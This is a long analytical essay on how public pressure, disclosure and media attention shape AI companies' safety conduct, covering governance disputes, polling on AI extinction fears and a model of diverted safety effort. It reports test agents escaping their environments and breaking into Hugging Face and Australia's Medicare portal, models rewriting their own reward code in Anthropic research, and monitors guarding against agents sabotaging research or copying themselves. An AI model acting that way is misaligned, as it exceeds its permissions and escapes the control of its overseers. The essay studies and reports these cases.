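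The new disclosure rule still made a difference. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines, relative to the others. Labour productivity also fell by about 0.9%. The researchers suggest that pressure from the stock market was one cause of these changes.

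This counts against the view that investors care only about accidents. They may have been willing to react to a poor safety record all along, but few had been looking at a mining regulator's website. The law also required companies to report citations, which are official findings that a mine has broken a specific rule. Investors could count citations and compare mines without any mining expertise.

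Publicity also changed behaviour without pressure from investors. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces that faced large fines for safety violations, usually at least $40,000. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but usually only the first got a press release. The economist Matthew Johnson used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to measure the effect of the press releases.

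Johnson found that a press release about one workplace was followed by 73% fewer violations at inspections of others in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries at those workplaces also fell. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. The employers seem to have worried mainly about how their own workers would respond. This fits the explanation based on who can hurt the company financially, because workers, like customers, can leave.

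Allmendinger and colleagues cite an example from AI, an audit whose published results led companies to improve their products. In 2018 researchers reported that facial analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Within seven months all three companies had released new versions with much smaller gaps. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had large gaps.

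In all three examples, someone outside the company had found a specific fault and published it in a form that allowed comparisons. The faults were also fairly common, and companies could fix most of them at a modest cost. Severe AI risks are harder to compare and harder to fix. Nobody can compare the number of catastrophes at one developer with the number at another, and fixing the problem might mean delaying a product worth billions of dollars.

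## Which disputes over AI governance reached a mass audience, and why?

A few disputes over how AI companies govern themselves have reached millions of people. The best known are OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon in February 2026, the break-ins by OpenAI's agents that came to light that summer, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. These cases show that a dispute can get mass attention without a visible product harm, such as an offensive picture or an injured user, but it is much less clear that the public was reacting to broken risk commitments.

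### Sam Altman's dismissal, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its stated duty was to humanity, not to investors. The board gave no details, so many people suspected that the directors had seen something frightening.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, the company's biggest investor. Apart from any loyalty to him, they had a financial motive, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had tried to hold him to account by dismissing him lost their seats.

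Investors hardly reacted. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% on the Friday but recovered on Monday, trailing the S&P 500 by only about half a percentage point over the two days.

The story made headlines around the world but did not make Americans more afraid of AI. YouGov (2023) found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023 that AI would end the human race, compared with 43% on 20 November, in the middle of the crisis. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that much of the public saw the dispute as an internal corporate matter.

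The official explanation encouraged that view. In March 2024, a law firm that had reviewed the dismissal concluded that it came from a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. A year later, the journalist Keach Hagey reported that safety procedures had been part of the problem. According to Hagey, Altman had told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but a director discovered that it had approved only one. If that is right, the most famous governance dispute in AI did involve a skipped safety check, but the public didn't hear about it until sixteen months after the dismissal.

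### Anthropic and the Pentagon, February 2026

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree. Amodei refused the day before the deadline, saying the company could not "in good conscience" accept the demand.

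On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government had previously used only for firms tied to foreign rivals. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same night.

Customers took sides within a day. On Saturday Claude, which had been outside the top 100 a month earlier, passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from one day to the next. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI added explicit limits on surveillance of Americans.

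These figures exaggerate how many people switched. A 295% rise means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but if one user in 10,000 normally deletes the app each day, that is still only four in 10,000. Claude's ranking had also been climbing since Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements earlier that month. Even so, this is the clearest example of ordinary customers rewarding one AI company and punishing another over governance.

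The government's punishment was potentially much larger. Anthropic told a court that the supply-chain label could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in late March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel order. Meanwhile the company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in June, mostly because businesses were buying more of its AI.

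Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The public could easily have seen a contradiction in a company resisting the Pentagon just after it had given way to competitive pressure. People still downloaded Claude in record numbers that weekend, so if they had heard about the dropped promise, it did not put many of them off.

The Pentagon dispute was much clearer than the abandoned promise to pause. It had an opponent, a deadline and two uses of AI that are easy to picture. Surveillance of Americans would also affect many of Claude's users, while the promise protected people in general from a danger that might never arise. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic kept its limits in the Pentagon dispute but abandoned a promise in the other case.

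### Agents that broke into other organisations, summer 2026

In July 2026 people learned that AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and entered real companies' systems without being asked to. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered both the escapes and that month's nationwide protests against data centers.

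In an open letter, more than 1,100 people who work at leading AI companies urged the American government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology. OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders signed it, Lichtenberg reports. Both companies paused some training while they investigated, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Most visible product harms have led to smaller changes in practice.

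By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one of the June cases, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

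The two break-ins had different audiences. Few people outside the software industry use Hugging Face, and the company could speak for itself. Nearly every Australian depends on Medicare, so politicians had to respond even though the agent had done little damage. The three-month delay was also easy for them to object to, because people don't need to understand AI to think a government should hear promptly about a breach of its health data. Evidently, a late incident report can cause anger when people know who should have received it.

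These incidents were concrete examples of loss of control in which no one was killed or injured. They had what Slovic called signal value because they suggested that worse could follow. Yet none drew nearly as much attention as a social media post did in September.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

Coxon had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

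Many people had given similar warnings before, some of them far more senior. Two earlier resignations make a useful comparison, with figures from Lichtenberg and, for Coxon, from Forlini (2026):

| | Position | Complaint | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Joint leader of OpenAI's superalignment team | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Member of Anthropic's safeguards team | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
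| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher, four months at Anthropic | AI companies are risking everyone's lives | Over 150 million in two days |

Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's. One person can view a post many times, and X's audience for AI news had probably grown, but these factors don't adequately explain such a large gap.

Leike's complaint was the closest of the three to a broken commitment, because OpenAI had reportedly never given his team the computing power it had promised. Coxon, who set off the biggest public alarm about AI companies' conduct, did not accuse his employer of breaking a promise. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, though he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

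#### Why people listened

Replies from Coxon's colleagues made the story much bigger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making AI safe if it is much smarter than people. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, said senior staff were the most worried. The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

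Staff normally have every reason to defend their company's product, so their admission that it might kill everyone is hard to dismiss. Coxon also left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. In a Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders meant their warnings of extinction, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

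PBS News Hour opened its programme with the story. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Amodei then published an essay urging the leading companies to slow down together, which Altman and Musk endorsed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that these calls further increased attention to AI risk.

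Coxon's warning did Anthropic little visible harm. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it went ahead with the sale two months later. It delayed its next model at the end of November, but by then it was also facing other pressures. The White House reached a voluntary accord with six AI companies three weeks after the post, which is too soon to attribute the accord to public alarm without evidence about when the talks began.

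Forlini complained that Coxon had left the public frightened and unsure what to do. That uncertainty may explain the lack of punishment. Customers who disliked OpenAI's Pentagon deal could delete ChatGPT and download Claude, but Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, so switching between them would have been pointless. There was also no feature to withdraw or missing report to demand.

### What the disputes had in common

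The table adds Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, which reached major newspapers but never became a mass concern.

| | Altman's dismissal | Pentagon dispute | Agent incidents | Coxon's resignation | Dropped promise to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Altman | Amodei and Hegseth | None | Coxon | None |
| Open conflict | Board against staff | Company against government | Limited at first | Former employee against two companies | Mostly among specialists |
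| Quotable claim | He was not "consistently candid" | Refusal "in good conscience" | AI broke out of its test environment | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | A safety company drops its safety promise |
| Identifiable victim | None, unless Altman counts | Anthropic | Hugging Face and the Australian government | None | None |
| Official response | Little at the time | A presidential order and court rulings | Australian plans for new rules | Immediate, from both American parties and in Britain | Little |
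| Broken risk commitment | Perhaps, but hidden | No, the company kept its limits | Not the main complaint | None alleged | Yes |

All three disputes that centred on a company's own decisions or people involved a named person and an open conflict. A dispute does not seem to need a victim to reach a mass audience, which counts against the theory that people must see someone suffer before they care. A quotable claim does not distinguish the famous cases from the less famous one, because "safety company drops its safety promise" is as easy to repeat as anything Altman's board said.

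These features cannot be the whole explanation. Leike was a named person in open conflict with his employer, and his line about shiny products was quotable, yet he reached only a fraction of Coxon's audience. The official response is also an incomplete explanation, because politicians usually respond to stories that are already big, although their comments then create more news.

In Altman's case, the public reacted mostly to a person. In the Pentagon dispute, it reacted to an easily understood fight over limits, with two well-known men on opposite sides. The agent incidents made a risk concrete, and Coxon's story was about what the people building AI privately believed. A large audience did not respond mainly to a broken risk commitment in any of these cases. They show that governance can get mass attention, but they give little reason to think that this attention helps enforce companies'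 promises.

### How extinction became a mass concern

Coxon's case is still a problem for a simple version of the salience explanation. The warning was about human extinction, which has no picture and no victim, and no disaster had occurred in September 2026. If that version were right, people should have ignored the warning as they ignored the others.

One possible explanation is that many people already believed AI could destroy humanity. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that this was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The best-known measure of public opinion after Coxon's post is a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted on 13–15 September 2026. It found that 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, together 63%.

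The pollsters asked different questions, so this can't be read as a ten-point rise. Someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction may well think extinction is unlikely. Wording can have a large effect. In a poll from late May and early June 2026, 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, about half of YouGov's figure from eight months earlier.

That poll, which Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents, shows better what was missing before September. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still did not name it, which leaves about 2% who did both. So among people who expected extinction, the share who ranked AI as a top issue was roughly

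2% / 27% ≈ 7%

Among everyone else it was about

(6% − 2%) / 73% ≈ 5%

Both figures are rough because of rounding, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat it as a political priority. Most people who believed this still worried more about other issues.

September therefore probably changed how much people thought and talked about extinction more than how many believed in it, as agenda-setting theory would predict. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described existing worries intensifying in offices and around dinner tables.

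Quinnipiac's polling also shows no rise in pessimism about AI's effect on people's own lives after three weeks of talk about extinction. This is the only poll question here that one pollster asked both shortly before and shortly after the surge. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the figure was 53% at the end of September.

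Asking people what worries them without mentioning AI would be a better test. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Before September 2026, 34% of Americans included AI. If researchers repeat the survey, a large rise in that share would show that people remembered Coxon's warning.

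### Did earlier events prepare the ground?

The agent incidents are an obvious possible explanation. They had been in the news for almost two months, and they gave readers who doubted that AI could ever escape human control an example of it happening to a real company. Coxon cited the recent cyber incidents when he explained his fears to Axios, and Marks mentioned them in his reply.

But if the incidents had been the main cause, people should have become especially afraid of AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and only 33% about autonomous agents. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the open letter in July caused no comparable alarm, even though it came right after the escapes and far more insiders signed it than spoke up in September.

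Lichtenberg gives more weight to data centers. Few people had strong feelings about data centers when Leike resigned in 2024. American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% of people opposed one in their own area. Most of that anger was about electricity bills and local development, and none of it was about extinction, but it made people ready to believe the worst of AI companies. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, which may have been slightly too early.

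AI companies had also been frightening people. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), published two weeks before Coxon's resignation, argued that Anthropic's constant talk of safety made all AI seem dangerous. Airlines stopped advertising their safety long ago because it reminded passengers of crashes. On this view, years of warnings meant to win trust had made people more willing to believe Coxon.

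YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a longer trend. The share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The Politico poll found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. It is hard to attribute a rise among liberals alone to a post that alarmed senators from both parties. Attitudes to a president who supports the industry may explain more of it.

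Coxon may also have been partly lucky. One way this happens is through what economists call an *availability cascade*, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described as a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. The claim may be true or false, and the cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post in the first hour, so an almost identical post on another day might have gone unnoticed. Lichtenberg points out that the data-center backlash can contribute, because a cascade starts more easily among people who are already angry.

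These causes can't be ranked from a single surge in attention. The agent incidents, the data-center backlash, the growing fear among liberals and OpenAI's release of Astra on 3 September all came before Coxon's post, and the surge may have required all of them together. The earlier resignations do show that a frightening claim from an insider was not enough by itself.

### Has the attention lasted?

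Public concern was still high at the end of September, when Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had found that most people wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. In late October, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on a survey in which more people feared AI than feared a loved one becoming seriously ill. These polls can't show what people thought by December, and people can tell a pollster they are afraid of AI without otherwise thinking much about it.

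Politics provides better evidence because it requires people to act. In the November midterm elections, voters favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, though they had many other reasons for their choices. Later that month, AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control, and critics accused Anthropic of recklessness as it sold shares to the public. Protesters were still targeting the company when it delayed its next model on 30 November.

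It is too early to tell whether concern about extinction can survive a quiet period, because three months is a short time in Downs's cycle of public attention and the events of October and November kept giving people new reasons to worry. Most demands so far have been for new rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. The same poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, which may be why so few people are asking them for better promises.

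## Does pressure over visible harms draw effort away from catastrophic risk?

Lawsuits and scandals have pushed AI developers to protect teenagers and block sexualised images. This work takes engineers, computing power and managers' time. If developers would otherwise have put these toward preventing catastrophes, public pressure could make AI more dangerous overall, and outsiders would not easily notice.

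### A model with two tasks

The standard model of this problem comes from an economics paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In one example, a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. The tests don't measure curiosity or creative thinking, only basic skills, so teachers have a reason to neglect whatever isn't tested.

An AI developer may be in a similar position. Let t₁ be its work on visible harms and t₂ its work on catastrophic risk. Audiences can see the results of the first kind of work, and they reward each unit of it with a benefit a, such as fewer lawsuits or better press. They cannot see the second kind, so they cannot reward it. The developer does some anyway because its leaders and staff care about catastrophes, and each unit is worth b to them. With a simple cost function, the developer's payoff is

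a·t₁ + b·t₂ − (½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂)

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of work costs more than the last. The number k describes how one kind of work affects the cost of the other. It is positive if they compete, for example because both need the same engineers. The developer keeps adding each kind of work until another unit would cost as much as it brings in:

a = t₁ + k·t₂ and b = t₂ + k·t₁

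Solving these gives

t₁ = (a − k·b) / (1 − k²) and t₂ = (b − k·a) / (1 − k²)

Suppose that k is 0.5 and that a and b are both 12. The developer does 8 units of each kind of work. Then a scandal raises a to 18:

t₁ = (18 − 6) / 0.75 = 16 and t₂ = (12 − 9) / 0.75 = 4

The company's total safety work has grown from 16 units to 20, so it can truthfully announce that it is doing more for safety than ever, even though its work on catastrophic risk has halved.

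The result reverses if the two kinds of work help each other, which makes k negative:

| | Visible harms, before and after the scandal | Catastrophic risk, before and after the scandal |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 8 → 16 | 8 → 4 |
| They are independent (k = 0) | 12 → 18 | 12 → 12 |
| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 24 → 32 | 24 → 28 |

The bottom row has higher numbers throughout because each kind of work reduces the effort the other requires. The numbers are invented, but they show that the diversion argument depends on whether k is positive.

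Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strongly to reward the task that people can see. If audiences could measure work on visible harms perfectly, the best reward in this example would be

a = B₁ − k·B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the public's benefit from another unit of each kind of work. If k is 0.5 and work on catastrophic risk is worth twice as much per unit, the best reward is zero. By similar reasoning, Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The owner can measure delay but not care, and the bonus would encourage the builder to rush.

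Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A developer can do this by giving research on catastrophic risk its own team and budget. Most people would accept this more readily than asking the public to ignore deaths linked to chatbots so that developers can focus on other risks. But a separate team solves the problem only if the company protects its resources. OpenAI set up a superalignment team but reportedly never gave it the promised computing power.

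### How developers divide their safety work

The most direct test would be to count the people doing each kind of work before and after a scandal. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers to list their technical safety teams, separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give staff numbers. Five returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", all of them in product safety. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Z.ai had reported 20 to 30 people across three teams but declined to describe their focus, so the two figures are not comparable.

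The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that about 373 people worked on AI safety at four companies, or 3.4% of their staff. Olson called this a rough estimate, and the combined total doesn't show how many of those people work on catastrophic risk.

Job advertisements are better documented, though they show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI in early March 2026, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research jobs of all kinds made up only 12% and 7%. If safety researchers are losing resources, they may be losing them mainly to sales rather than to child safety work.

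Insiders' accounts fit this reading. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) that about half of its roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) were gone. He said those who focused on the subject were being "increasingly marginalized". This is one former employee's recollection, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm it. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024.

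Both men spoke before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, so pressure over chatbot deaths cannot have caused the decline they described. OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, but nobody has shown that it moved the staff to work on visible harms.

Published research seems to have shifted away from visible harms, contrary to the diversion argument. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. About 15% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability. Within that work, the companies focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release, while their interest in bias declined. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems in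 products already in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice.

Papers are an imperfect measure of effort. As Strauss and colleagues point out, companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down the harm their products do, so they may study it without publishing. Much alignment research also makes products more useful and has little to do with catastrophes. The data end before the Raines sued OpenAI and before Grok's sexualised images, so they would not show a later shift towards visible harms.

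### Grades for present and future harms

The AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades developers, has separate categories for current harms and existential safety. A comparison of the last two editions offers a weak test of diversion:

| | Current harms, Dec 2025 | Current harms, July 2026 | Existential safety, Dec 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D | D+ |
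| OpenAI | C− | C | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F | F |
| Z.ai | D | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | C− | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | F |

In July 2026 seven of the nine companies got higher grades for current harms than for existential safety, and the other two failed both. The grades measure results and plans rather than effort, so this gap doesn't show that developers put more effort into the harms people can see. The grade for current harms depends heavily on how models perform in standard safety tests. To do well on existential safety, a company needs a credible plan for controlling AI that may surpass people. Perhaps nobody knows how to write such a plan, so a developer could get a D even if most of its safety staff worked on the problem.

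Changes over time are slightly more informative. If pressure over visible harms were diverting effort, grades for current harms should rise while grades for existential safety fall. No company followed that pattern, and Anthropic and OpenAI improved in both categories. But five of the eight companies graded in both editions started with an F for existential safety, so only three could have shown a decline. The panel's membership also changed between editions, and the Future of Life Institute added safety incidents and military use to the category for current harms, so small changes in a grade may not reflect changes at the companies.

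### What companies built after scandals

Scandals arguably also help with catastrophic risk. They can give safety staff money and authority they would not otherwise get, and some of what those staff build is useful against more than one kind of danger.

The best-documented example is OpenAI's system for withdrawing a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it could quickly roll back to an earlier model worldwide or restrict what a model can do, such as its use of tools. It had used a rollback to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update and had added lessons from such incidents to its emergency plans. If OpenAI discovered after a release that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could withdraw that model the same way, but this would not help if someone had already stolen the model's weights.

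OpenAI also combined the two kinds of risk in one job. In December 2025 it advertised for a new head of preparedness, who runs its safety framework. When Altman announced the job, he mentioned AI models' effect on mental health and their growing ability to find security flaws as new challenges. Concern about chatbot users may have helped to justify a senior post that also covers catastrophic risks, but it may equally have added to that person's workload.

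The same uncertainty applies to money. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a main focus. According to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute, this includes support for independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI linked to a new institute for young people's safety as an example of the work on standards. It did not say in those answers what share of the money would go to each kind of risk.

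Some research suggests that fixing a visible fault can reduce a more dangerous one. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks they could cheat at, the first by flattering users about their political views. In a few attempts at a later task, the models rewrote the code that calculated their own reward. When the researchers trained the flattery away, this tampering became less common but did not stop. It was rare to begin with, and the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage cheating, so the result shows only that the two faults can be connected.

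One reviewer on the Index's panel doubts that one method will cover everything. The reviewer argued that in several of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, alignment is arguably "working 'too well'", because the models flatter vulnerable people and follow malicious users' instructions. On that view, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully could make both problems worse.

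Work on severe risks can also produce useful tools. OpenAI uses another AI model to monitor its internal coding agents. The monitor reads their full conversations and reasoning and alerts staff to suspicious actions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it was strengthening its internal safeguards because models with strong hacking skills could sabotage its research or copy themselves elsewhere. It did not mention a scandal. So developers do some of this work without public anger, which is the assumption behind b in the model.

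This suggests that k varies by task. Estimating users' ages takes engineers' time and does almost nothing to stop a model from escaping human control, so k is probably positive. For emergency withdrawal, k is probably negative. The reaction to a scandal may therefore matter less than what the company builds in response. A regulator that demands better incident response will do more to reduce catastrophic risk than one that demands a pop-up.

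### Should present harms come first?

Diversion is a problem only if the work it displaces was worth more than the work it adds. In the example with k = 0.5, the scandal adds 8 units of work on visible harms and removes 4 units of work on catastrophic risk. The public is worse off only if a unit of work on catastrophic risk is worth more than twice as much as a unit of work on visible harms.

Many people think work on catastrophic risk is worth less than work on present harms. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In the Fortune article about OpenAI's departing safety staff, the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun are listed among those who consider the threat to humanity overhyped, partly because they thought artificial general intelligence was still decades away. That forecast has become much harder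 to defend since 2024, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it. Present harms have real victims, and developers can find out whether a remedy works, whereas nobody can check whether a safeguard has prevented a catastrophe that might never have happened.

One member of the Index's panel made a similar criticism of developers' own testing, calling its narrow focus on dangerous capabilities "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". If that reviewer is right, the serious imbalance is that developers neglect people their products are already hurting, and lawsuits help correct it.

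*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* also raises an objection about fairness, arguing that wealthy countries' focus on extinction can leave them ignorant of actual suffering in poorer ones. It gives the example of Kenya, where disinformation campaigns were doing damage before today's chatbots existed. People in such places have little influence over AI companies and may reasonably doubt that those companies should put a distant catastrophe first.

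*Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with a basic principle of risk management, that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Even someone who thinks extinction is improbable therefore has a reason to want some work on preventing it. This is a convincing argument against doing nothing, but it does not settle how many engineers should work on each problem. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much another engineer would reduce that likelihood, and nobody has good estimates of either.

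### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

The *Nature* editorial reflects the opposite worry, that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

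Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Depending on the experiment, everyone then judged whether AI could cause each of several effects, how likely each effect was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

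One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, about three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

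Reading five headlines once is very different from months of news coverage, and the experiments took place in 2024, long before attention to extinction surged in September 2026. More importantly, Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not how companies allocate effort. A person can become more worried about two things at once, but an engineer can't spend the same hours on both age checks and weapons filters. The experiments are evidence against the claim that one concern distracts the public from another, but they don't test whether developers divert effort.

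In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi said that public debate about the two kinds of risk "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Campaigning on one may even help the other. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. It argues that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action. It was written before Coxon's warning reached a mass audience.

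Lawmakers have limited time, so they could be easier to distract than survey participants. California's legislature still passed bills on both catastrophic risk and visible harms in 2025. The governor signed Senate Bill 53, which covers safety frameworks, on 29 September, and a bill on companion chatbots two weeks later.

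## Can a broken commitment be made clear to people who are not experts?

California's Senate Bill 53 is one of several attempts to make it easier to see when an AI developer has broken a commitment. Others involve grading companies, tracking their deadlines, sending in auditors or requiring them to report accidents. All of these attempts rest on the idea that audiences would punish more broken risk commitments if they could understand them.

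### How clear information could change developers' behaviour

In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign contracts that stopped them from criticising the company. People who were not experts could see what was wrong, even without a picture or an injured user, and OpenAI soon dropped the clauses. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) mention this case in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, where they use game theory to study when publicity could make developers safer without any law.

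The model has two groups of players. Developers build either a safe product, which costs extra, or an unsafe one, and they gain whenever someone adopts it. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose from adopting an unsafe one, but they can't tell which is which. Some users follow good media, which investigate developers and are right with probability q, but following them takes money or effort. Others follow bad media, which are free but only guess. Over time, players copy whoever is doing better.

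In one of the paper's settings, each adoption is worth 0.4 to the developer, and building safely costs it 0.1. If a share s of users follow good media, building safely pays when

s × (2q − 1) × 0.4 > 0.1

Here 2q − 1 is how much more likely those users are to adopt a safe product than an unsafe one. If the media are right 90% of the time, 31% of users following them is enough to make safety worthwhile. Safety isn't worthwhile if the media are right only 60% of the time, even when every user follows them.

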